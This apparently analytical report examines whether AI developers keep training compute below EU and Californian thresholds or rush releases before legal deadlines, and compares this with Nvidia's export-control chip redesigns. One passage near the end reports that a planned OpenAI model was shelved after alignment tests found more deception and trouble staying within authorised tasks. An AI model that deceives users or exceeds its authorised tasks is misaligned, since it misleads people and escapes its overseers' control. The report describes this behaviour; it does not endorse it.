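A few developers could therefore be deliberately training just below a threshold even if the data show no obvious cluster there, and a small cluster wouldn't prove that they were. Individual cases are more informative, particularly when a company discloses its own figures.

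### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used "considerably less", according to the announcement as quoted by backslashN. The totals include reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. According to IT之家, he acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue was too important to keep it secret.

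Anthropic didn't say which models are below the threshold or give a compute figure for any of them. "Most" could include many of the smaller Claude models, which nobody would expect to need 10^26 FLOP. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold and that Opus 5.5 probably is too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 are below it.

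Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 on Anthropic's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Opus 5.5 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's definition of a frontier model leaves out a model almost as capable as the best one Anthropic sells.

The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored 186.3. Their compute could be well above 10^26. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's total includes the compute that other models used to generate training data, which counts under the EU's rules. A model that used "considerably less" than 10^26 could be on either side of the EU's 10^25 line, and staying below that line would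 avoid many more duties.

Nesov's comment also shows how unreliable outside estimates can be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. If they are in fact below the line, that guess was at least three times too high. He now suspects, among other things, that Anthropic trained them with 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. Chips commonly perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so someone can know exactly which chips a company used and for how long, and still be wrong by a factor of two.

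### How efficiency brings models under a fixed line

Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, much faster than the doubling every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year) found in older research. The table gives the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

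| Time from now | Efficiency doubles every nine months | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 months | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 24 months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match the same model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. Its training run would then fall below both the American and European thresholds, even if the developer had not considered either.

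More efficient training explains how a model below the line can be so capable, but not why its developer stopped there. A company with a more efficient method could use the same compute to train a better model, and developers competing for the frontier usually want to do that. If the compute in Anthropic's largest runs had also grown fivefold a year, more of its models would probably have been above 10^26 by 2026, so something other than efficiency must have kept the runs small.

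OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the break in this pattern to a shortage of chips and to ways of improving a model that need less compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Meanwhile, training models to reason was producing similar gains with much less compute.

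The law is a poor explanation for GPT-5's size. When GPT-5 was released, the US executive order had been revoked and California's governor had not yet signed SB 53, so no American rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold was in force. Training a slightly smaller model than GPT-4.5 would not have avoided the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold either. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which OpenAI would have had to cut by more than 84 percent to get below that threshold.

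Serving costs also favour smaller models. A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and the running cost depends heavily on the number of active parameters. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model even if it could easily afford to train a larger one.

### Did Anthropic have a reason to game the threshold?

Anthropic knew about the threshold. It had supported SB 53, which took effect before the company released most of these models. The law does not require transparency or incident reports for models below the threshold.

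But staying below the threshold would have saved Anthropic little, because it already publishes detailed safety reports on its models and needs a safety framework if even one of them is above the threshold. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, a company that games the law also trains right up to the threshold, perhaps leaving some room for later training. A run that used "considerably less" was therefore probably the size Anthropic wanted.

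Anthropic's request for a lower US threshold is also evidence against gaming, because a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover many of the models it has now said are below 10^26. A sceptic could reply that the request carried little risk while Congress hadn't acted, and that a lower threshold might hurt smaller rivals more. The request also came only in June 2026, after Anthropic had chosen the size of at least some of that year's models. Anthropic's disclosure that its models were below 10^26 is stronger evidence, because a company using the threshold to avoid scrutiny would have good reason to let people go on overestimating its compute.

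Efficiency, limited chips and the cost of serving customers therefore explain training runs below the thresholds better than deliberate avoidance does. The law could still have had a small influence. If engineers were undecided between 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it could have led them to choose the smaller run, and nobody outside the company would know.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even while doing research as fast as it could. Compute would still matter greatly, but much of it would go to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer would then lose very little by staying below the threshold, so even a modest compliance cost would make avoiding the threshold worthwhile. Anthropic may not have intended to avoid it in 2026, but another company could use the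 same approach to do so deliberately.

### Other possible cases

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 for anyone to download, are plausible candidates for training below the threshold. OpenAI could easily have trained larger models, but it had a legal reason not to, because the AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they are systemic-risk models. OpenAI reported that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, training used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

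Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is unlikely to bring the total to 10^25. A model with 200 billion active parameters would have had to generate about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach that total. OpenAI also designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which limited its size regardless of the law. A developer trying to make the best model it could under the EU's threshold would have used much more compute.

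DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024, was also well below the threshold. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and used them unusually efficiently. For the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, Epoch AI's method based on test scores gave an estimate 4.6 times the true figure. The same error would have put V3 at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outsider could easily have thought it was above the threshold.

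Two other open models came closer. Meta trained Llama 3 70B with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24. Both came out in 2024, after EU legislators had settled on a threshold of 10^25. But about 70 billion parameters was already a popular size, because customers could run such models on a single server. A few months after Llama 3 70B, Meta also released Llama 3.1-405B, which it trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. A company trying to stay below the threshold wouldn't have released that model.

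Mistral, a French company, had perhaps the strongest motive to stay below the threshold. It was smaller than its American rivals, sold mainly to European customers and was approaching 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the reported cost of training and a cloud provider's chip prices, but this is uncertain enough that the model could be on either side of the threshold. Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, which suggests that Mistral was willing to exceed the threshold. However, the duties did not apply until more than a year later, and both models qualified for the long transition period. A Mistral model from 2026 with a published compute figure would be better evidence.

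### The 10^26 line under the US executive order

Executive Order 14110 was in force from 30 October 2023 until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. In that time, no developer released a model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The first model above that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimates, was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The timing looks suspicious, especially since the growth trend in training compute suggested that models would cross 10^26 FLOP sooner. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold growth per year, the largest models should have reached 10^26 about a year later, in spring 2024.

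But xAI must have started training Grok-3 before the order ended. Epoch estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with 200,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that would take 67 days, so a model released in February must have been in training by December. At that rate, the run would have passed 10^26 operations after about two weeks, while the order was still in force. The order required companies to notify the government about training, not just releases, so waiting for the revocation to release the model would not have removed the duty.

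Chips are again a plausible reason for the delay. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. H100s are about three times as fast, so replacing every chip with an H100 would have allowed a run of about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is almost exactly the same. A company needed a considerably larger cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP, and few were available in 2024.

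GPT-4.5 may have crossed the threshold. Epoch's estimate has low precision, and an error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction would give a range from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Companies sent their reports under the order to the government, so we can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI or anyone else reported a run above the threshold. The order mainly required developers to share information, which was a weak reason for a leading company to accept a worse model.

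### Records that would settle the question

Notifications to the EU's AI Office would show how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP and give their developers' compute estimates. If there were many models at 2 or 3 × 10^25 but almost none between 1 and 1.6 × 10^25, that would suggest developers were avoiding the threshold. Because the notifications don't cover models below the threshold, they could show a gap above it but not an excess of models below it.

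The AI Office could get data on models below the 10^25 threshold by asking for technical documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must record training compute even for these models, although many open models are exempt. The Commission could then publish the number of models in each compute range without naming companies. This would remove most of the error in outside estimates, but there would still be too few models for a strong statistical test, and legacy models would be missing until August 2027.

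A developer's planning records would be more useful than any distribution of training compute. Suppose a company reserved enough chips for a run of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, received a legal memo about the AI Act, and then cut the run to 9.5 × 10^24. Even for a single model, the order of these events would be strong evidence that the law prompted the cut. If the company instead cut the run after an experiment found a better training method, the law probably wasn't the reason.

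Regulators could ask for such records in an investigation, and outside evaluators may also see them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心. These evaluators would mainly test unreleased models, but if their access included training plans, they could also check whether a company had changed the size of a training run because of a threshold.

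A new US law would provide another test. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, developers with no European business would have their first reason to stay below it. Researchers could compare how the size of those developers' training runs changed after the announcement with how it changed at companies already subject to the EU's rules. They would need compute figures for both groups, including for runs already planned when the law was announced.

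## Did releases cluster before the deadlines?

If developers rushed to beat a legal deadline, some releases should have moved from after it to before it (pull-forward), leaving a surplus before the deadline and a dip afterwards. The dip is important because a busy month before a deadline may just be part of a busy year.

### Twenty releases around three dates

The table covers the six weeks before and after each of three dates: 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began; 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect; and 2 August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines. It includes every new general-purpose language model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI except each company's smallest models. Models released together count as one release. The table excludes coding, image and cybersecurity models, previews for selected organisations, and old models returning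 to the market.

| Release | Model | Days from legal date | Available in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Around 2 August 2025** | | | |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | −24 | Unclear |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | −1 | Unclear |
| 5 August | gpt-oss | +3 | Yes |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | +3 | Yes |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | +5 | Yes, same day |
| **Around 1 January 2026** | | | |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | −38 | Yes |
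| 4 December | Gemini 3 Deep Think | −28 | Unclear |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | −21 | Yes, same day |
| 17 December | Gemini 3 Flash | −15 | Yes |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +35 | Yes |
| **Around 2 August 2026** | | | |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −33 | Yes |
| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | −25 | Six days later |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | −24 | Yes |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | −12 | Yes |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | −9 | Yes |
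| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | +10 | Yes, same day |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | +11 | Yes |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | +30 | Yes |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | +31 | Unclear |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | +32 | Yes |

Most of the dates for summer 2026 come from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the log of a tracker of leading models. "Yes" means the company offered the model in the EU, though not always from the first day. Companies' own dates can differ slightly. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give 24 July for Claude Opus 5, but its EU filing, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), gives 23 July. A one-day difference doesn't affect this count, though it could have mattered at the start of August 2025.

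Eleven releases came before the legal dates and nine came after. If each release were equally likely to fall on either side, 11 or more of the 20 would come before the dates 41 percent of the time. But with only 20 releases, this comparison can detect only a large effect. If developers had moved half the releases due after the dates to before them, the split would have been about 15 to 5, and 15 or more would come before the dates by chance only 2 percent of the time. If they had moved one in five, the split would have been 12 to 8, and 12 or more would come before the dates by chance a quarter of the time.

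### The last fortnight

A rush lasting only a few days could be hard to see in a six-week count. Suppose that three releases are normal in a fortnight and that companies choose their dates independently. The number of releases then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k releases as

P(k) = 3^k × e^(−3) / k!

By chance, a fortnight would have seven or more releases about 3 percent of the time, and six or more about 8 percent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only when a fortnight has at least seven releases.

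DemandSphere's log, which also covers Chinese companies and smaller developers, has 19 launches between 1 April and 20 June 2026, or about three a fortnight. These counts treat models released together as one launch and leave out upgrades from preview to full release. There were three launches in the fortnight before the 2 August 2026 deadline, about the usual rate, and six in the fortnight after. There were 10 in the six weeks before the deadline and 14 in the six weeks after, the opposite of what we would expect if developers had brought releases forward to beat it.

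Together, the four companies in the table release about one model a fortnight, so four in a fortnight would be unusual. They released one in the fortnight before 2 August 2025 and three in the fortnight after. They released none in the fortnight before SB 53 took effect and none in the fortnight after. For 2 August 2026, the count was two before and two after.

### GPT-5 and the August 2025 deadline

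On 1 August 2025, VasuGPT's newsletter *Why Is OpenAI Rushing GPT-5?* (2025) predicted that OpenAI would probably release GPT-5 within days to avoid the AI Act's new duties, and gave the same reason for the summer's other launches. But OpenAI missed the deadline and released the model on 7 August, in the EU and elsewhere, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) confirms. By late July, observers had widely expected a release in early August, according to *GPT 5*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

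OpenAI could have gained legacy status for GPT-5 by releasing it six days earlier. With the invented costs in the earlier timing example, the earlier release would have cost about $0.3 million, far less than the $10 million benefit. OpenAI may have valued legacy status at much less than $10 million, perhaps because it planned to sign the code of practice and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. The model may also not have been ready.

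Two other models came out just after the date, but they are weaker evidence that companies weren't rushing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with far less than 10^25 FLOP and released it openly, so it probably had few duties to avoid. Claude Opus 4.1 was an update to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. If both came from the same pretraining run, Anthropic could argue that the update had legacy status whenever it came out. However, the Commission did not publish the guidelines that support this argument until 18 July.

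Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think one day before the deadline, but it would have gained little by rushing. It had announced the model in May and was already selling Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which Deep Think was based, so it could make the same argument about legacy status.

### The quiet January of 2026

The count around SB 53 looks most like pull-forward, with four releases before the date and one after. With five releases, chance alone would put at least four before the date 19 percent of the time. The four companies were also quiet for most of January 2025, when California had no such law. Companies often try to finish projects before the end-of-year holidays, which could produce the same pattern every winter.

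The imbalance also shrinks, to seven releases before and four after, if the count covers eight weeks on each side. The longer period adds GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a test version of Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. TeamDay's *The Most Packed Month in AI History* lists those three February releases.

Companies also had little to gain by releasing models before California's deadline. They would mainly have avoided publishing a transparency report on each model, and the leading developers already published similar reports. Some of the models may have been below the law's threshold anyway.

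### Why July 2026 was so busy

Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, calls July 2026 the busiest month yet for frontier models. The AI Act is a poor explanation for the cluster, because developers had the same duties for a model released that July as for one released in August.

The US government had a more direct effect on the timing. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June after an export-control directive, and restored access on 1 July. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-vetted organisations on 26 June, then released it generally on 9 July after a Commerce Department review. Without that review, GPT-5.6, one of July's main launches, might have come out in June.

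Build Fast with AI, a technology site, attributes the cluster of releases between 8 and 16 July to competitors wanting to share the news cycle once OpenAI had chosen 9 July. It offers no evidence from inside the companies, but the explanation is plausible. If one company's launch does make another's more likely, crowded fortnights could occur by chance more often than the Poisson calculation suggests.

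In May, Digital Applied's *Frontier Model Q3 2026 Release Forecast* (2026) predicted that the third quarter would be the year's busiest for frontier launches. It cited hardware availability and the time companies needed to evaluate their models. Either could explain why releases continued at a similar pace after 2 August.

### Testing time

A company in a hurry would save time mainly on final testing and documentation, so a rushed model might come out after unusually short testing or without a safety report.

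xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published one on 20 August. The missing report fits a rush to beat the August deadline, but xAI hadn't published one with Grok 3 in February either. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents with GPT-5, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.1 on the day they released them.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. Short testing just before August 2025 therefore would not by itself show that a company was responding to the law. Researchers would need to compare it with the same company's testing in other months, but companies rarely publish when testing starts and ends.

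The training summaries that companies file under the AI Act are a partial substitute, because they give the latest date of data collection. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on some data from July 2026 and placed the model on the EU market on 23 July, so it had about three weeks at most to test any version trained on that data. It could have tested earlier versions for much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and had finished collecting data for it by August, which left more than three months for further training and testing.

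The difference doesn't show that Anthropic rushed. The two companies may collect and use data differently, and Anthropic had no legal reason to release in July. But repeating the calculation for many models could show whether the gap between data collection and release shrinks before a legal deadline and widens afterwards.

### A rush to publish documents

The date when fines became possible seems to have affected paperwork much more than releases. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. In December 2025, Open Future, a digital policy group, found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's latest models had come out in the EU without anything close to such a summary. It suggested that companies were delaying until the Commission could enforce the rules.

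Maynard checked the filings in mid-2026 and reported that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still hadn't used the template. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that all three had published summaries by 7 August. The lab also noted that many more providers had submitted summaries as enforcement began. It had trouble finding some of the summaries, so Maynard may have missed a few that already existed.

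| Model | Release | Date on summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days late |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 days late |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 (EU) | 8 July 2026 | 6 days early |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 (EU) | 23 July 2026 | Same day |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day early |

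OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release. The summary for GPT-5.6 Luna was two weeks late, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026). By September, OpenAI had the summary ready before the launch, as its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows. These are the dates of the latest updates, so earlier versions could have existed.

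In the GPT-5.2 filing, OpenAI also says the model is not a modification of an earlier one and gives it its own date of entry to the EU market. So OpenAI doesn't seem to be claiming that GPT-5.2 inherited legacy status from a model released before August 2025.

Compliance remains incomplete even though fines are available. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 as found and 46 as missing, so the missing share remained at about a third. The missing summaries include those for Claude Opus 4.1, gpt-oss and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released after enforcement began. GPT-5 is on neither the found list nor the missing list.

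Many of the published summaries contain little detail. In the lab's August 2026 assessment, they averaged about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The late summaries suggest that some companies waited until fines were possible, then did roughly the minimum. Since they were willing to miss a legal duty for months, it is less surprising that they didn't bring releases forward to avoid it. Microsoft, by contrast, published summaries early for Phi-1 and Phi-2, two small models from 2023 that didn't need them until August 2027.

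### Late and withheld releases in Europe

Regulation can also make a company release a model later or keep it out of a market. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US release, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

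GovAI's study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of these delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The study also compares European release dates with American ones, so it wouldn't show whether a company had brought a release forward everywhere to beat a European deadline.

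The study didn't cover xAI, and it ended before the company released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the model's EU release date. When a user of Cursor, a coding tool, asked why the model was missing, a reply on Cursor's forum cited "notification requirements under the EU AI Act". The thread, *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, doesn't explain what xAI was waiting for. The Act requires a notice but not the Commission's permission, so xAI may simply have needed more time for paperwork.

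xAI dated the summary 8 July, so it had apparently planned the six-day gap by launch day. Its next model, Grok 4.6, reached the EU on the same day as everywhere else, according to SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* (2026). That suggests xAI had to deal with a one-off problem. Grok 4.6 was also a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so it may have needed less new documentation.

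The forum reply is the clearest public statement linking a model's release date to the AI Act, and it describes a delay. No company has said that it brought a release forward to beat any of the three dates, and no known leak or study shows one doing so. A company that did this would have little reason to announce it, but hundreds of people work on a major launch and details often leak. The lack of any such report is therefore some evidence against a large rush, though not against a company moving a release by a few days.

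### Staged access and a cancelled launch

Companies increasingly give a powerful model to selected users before the public. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners, and its stated reason was to prevent misuse, particularly cybercrime, and to give defenders time to prepare, rather than to comply with the AI Act. The lawyer Kuśmierz (2026) suggested in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* that other companies would soon need to take a similar approach to comply with the Act, whose guidance on systemic risk recommends staged access.

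Google released Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders on 30 September 2026 and made it generally available on 13 October (Google, 2026). It also gave cybersecurity as its reason for limiting access. A model released in stages has two release dates, and the choice between them could change how much pull-forward researchers find. The table uses GPT-5.6's general release on 9 July, but its limited release on 26 June also falls within six weeks of the August date, so the count is the same either way.

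Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The tests reportedly found more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

There is no public evidence that the law caused the decision, though OpenAI's lawyers might well have supported it, since the EU had been able to fine the company for almost two months by then. OpenAI also has its own reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users. The episode shows that a leading company can give up a planned release date because of test results, even under strong competition. A company willing to do this is less likely to cut five weeks of testing to save a modest compliance cost.

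### The next two dates

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state opened its registration portal for developers in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and the attorney general has set up an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have little reason to rush out models before the Act takes effect, because they have to register however early they release them, and most of their other duties under the Act already apply in California.

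If releases cluster in December 2026, the end-of-year holidays will again be a possible cause. Researchers should compare the count with those from earlier winters, using a rule they set before seeing the results. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, which could make it harder to tell which state's rules a company was responding to.

Before the EU's deadline for legacy models on 2 August 2027, companies may publish another batch of documents or withdraw old models. But they already retire models quickly. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the model's retirement date on one of Google's platforms as 19 November, four months later. A model withdrawn worldwide in July 2027 could therefore be obsolete. If a company withdraws it only in the EU, the deadline is a much more likely reason.

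## What happened under chip export controls and in other industries

US controls on AI chips have produced both of the responses that are hard to find among AI developers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed products to stay within the limits, and Chinese companies hurried to buy chips before the next restriction. Economists have also measured how companies in older industries respond to size limits and deadlines.

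### Chips made to fit the limits

In October 2022, the US government began to require a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and said it would refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both:

- a link speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s)
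- a processing performance of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for example, has a processing performance of 300 × 16 = 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with a link speed of 600 GB/s and a performance of 4,992. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023), that was the only difference between the two chips. Nvidia then adapted its newer H100 for China as the H800, which had about half the H100's link speed, according to a Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

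Nvidia's first redesign was quick. Fortune (2023) reports that the company disclosed in August 2022 that the restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. The redesigned chip, the A800, went into production in the third quarter of that year, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia also said the chip met the government's "clear test" and that customers couldn't reprogram it to exceed the limit.

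This was threshold gaming rather than evasion. CSET describes the chips as legal products that companies developed to comply with the rule while still selling to China. But the chips defeated much of the rule's purpose. The Bureau concluded that they could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link speed limit, so any data-centre chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added limits on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining several weaker ones.

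The new limits had several tiers. For a chip the size of the H100 (814 square millimetres), a performance of 2,400 or more required at least advance notice to the government. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, about 1 percent below that line.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
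| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | About half the H100's | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

Going by the chips' published speeds, Nvidia cut about 85 percent of the H100's processing performance to make the H20 legal, but it restored the full chip-to-chip link speed because the government no longer limited it. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed.

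Nvidia had a new chip on the market within months of each rule, while officials took a year to respond to the first redesign and 18 months for the second. A developer that found a good way around the EU's compute threshold could probably also use it for a year or more before the EU changed the law.

Nvidia designed the A800 to get under a limit of 600 GB/s, and the chip was a third below it. This also weakens the argument that Anthropic can't have been gaming the 10^26 threshold because many of its models were well below it.

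Chipmakers can't avoid the limits by putting several weak chips on one circuit board, because the rule counts their combined performance. Buyers had more success by going abroad. The Bureau cites reports that Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres in other countries. In 2023, it extended the controls to 43 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips. CSET notes that these companies could still rent access to chips from foreign cloud companies. Moving abroad would be less useful for avoiding the EU's AI rules, which depend on where a developer offers a model rather than where it trained it.

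### Buying H20s before the ban

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export H20 chips to China. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which republishes a Nikkei Asia investigation, reports that the three companies had begun preparing in 2024 for a possible restriction. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025.

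Estimates of the rush vary widely, partly because some count orders and others count sales.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H20 shipments in 2024 | About 1 million chips, $12 billion | Analysts' estimate |
| Chinese orders, January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | Two unnamed people |
| Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than $12 billion | Unnamed person |
| H20 sales, 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | Nvidia |
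| Further H20 sales Nvidia couldn't deliver by 27 April | $2.5 billion | Nvidia |
| H20 sales lost in the next quarter | About $8 billion | Nvidia's forecast |

Liu reported the $16 billion figure in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (2025) compares it with Nvidia's average quarterly revenue from China, about $4.3 billion, and concludes that the largest buyers quadrupled their purchases. But the $16 billion was in orders, not sales, and Nvidia delivered far less than its customers ordered.

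NVIDIA's results give a more reliable estimate. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in a little over ten weeks, a rate of about $5.7 billion a quarter. The 2024 estimate from Fortune (2025) works out to $3 billion a quarter. On these figures, the quarterly rate nearly doubled, but the real increase was smaller because the H20 wasn't on sale for all of 2024.

Nvidia's figures also make the reported orders more plausible. Its sales before the ban, the deliveries it couldn't make and the sales it expected to lose in the next quarter add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion Liu reported. If the two totals cover mostly the same orders, customers had received less than a third of what they wanted when the ban took effect.

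Demand for DeepSeek's models and stockpiling ahead of the ban probably both contributed to the orders. Fortune cites a Reuters report that attributed the surge to demand for the models, which had become popular early in 2025. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the industry had widely anticipated the restriction and that every major company had been stockpiling. The sales figures can't separate the two effects. A drop in sales after the deadline would normally suggest that customers had bought early, but here the ban would have stopped sales whether or not they had.

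Being late cost Nvidia a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20s and for supplies it had committed to buy. An AI developer that paid to speed up a training run but missed the deadline would also have wasted the extra money, though it could still release the model and comply.

### Memory and chipmaking equipment

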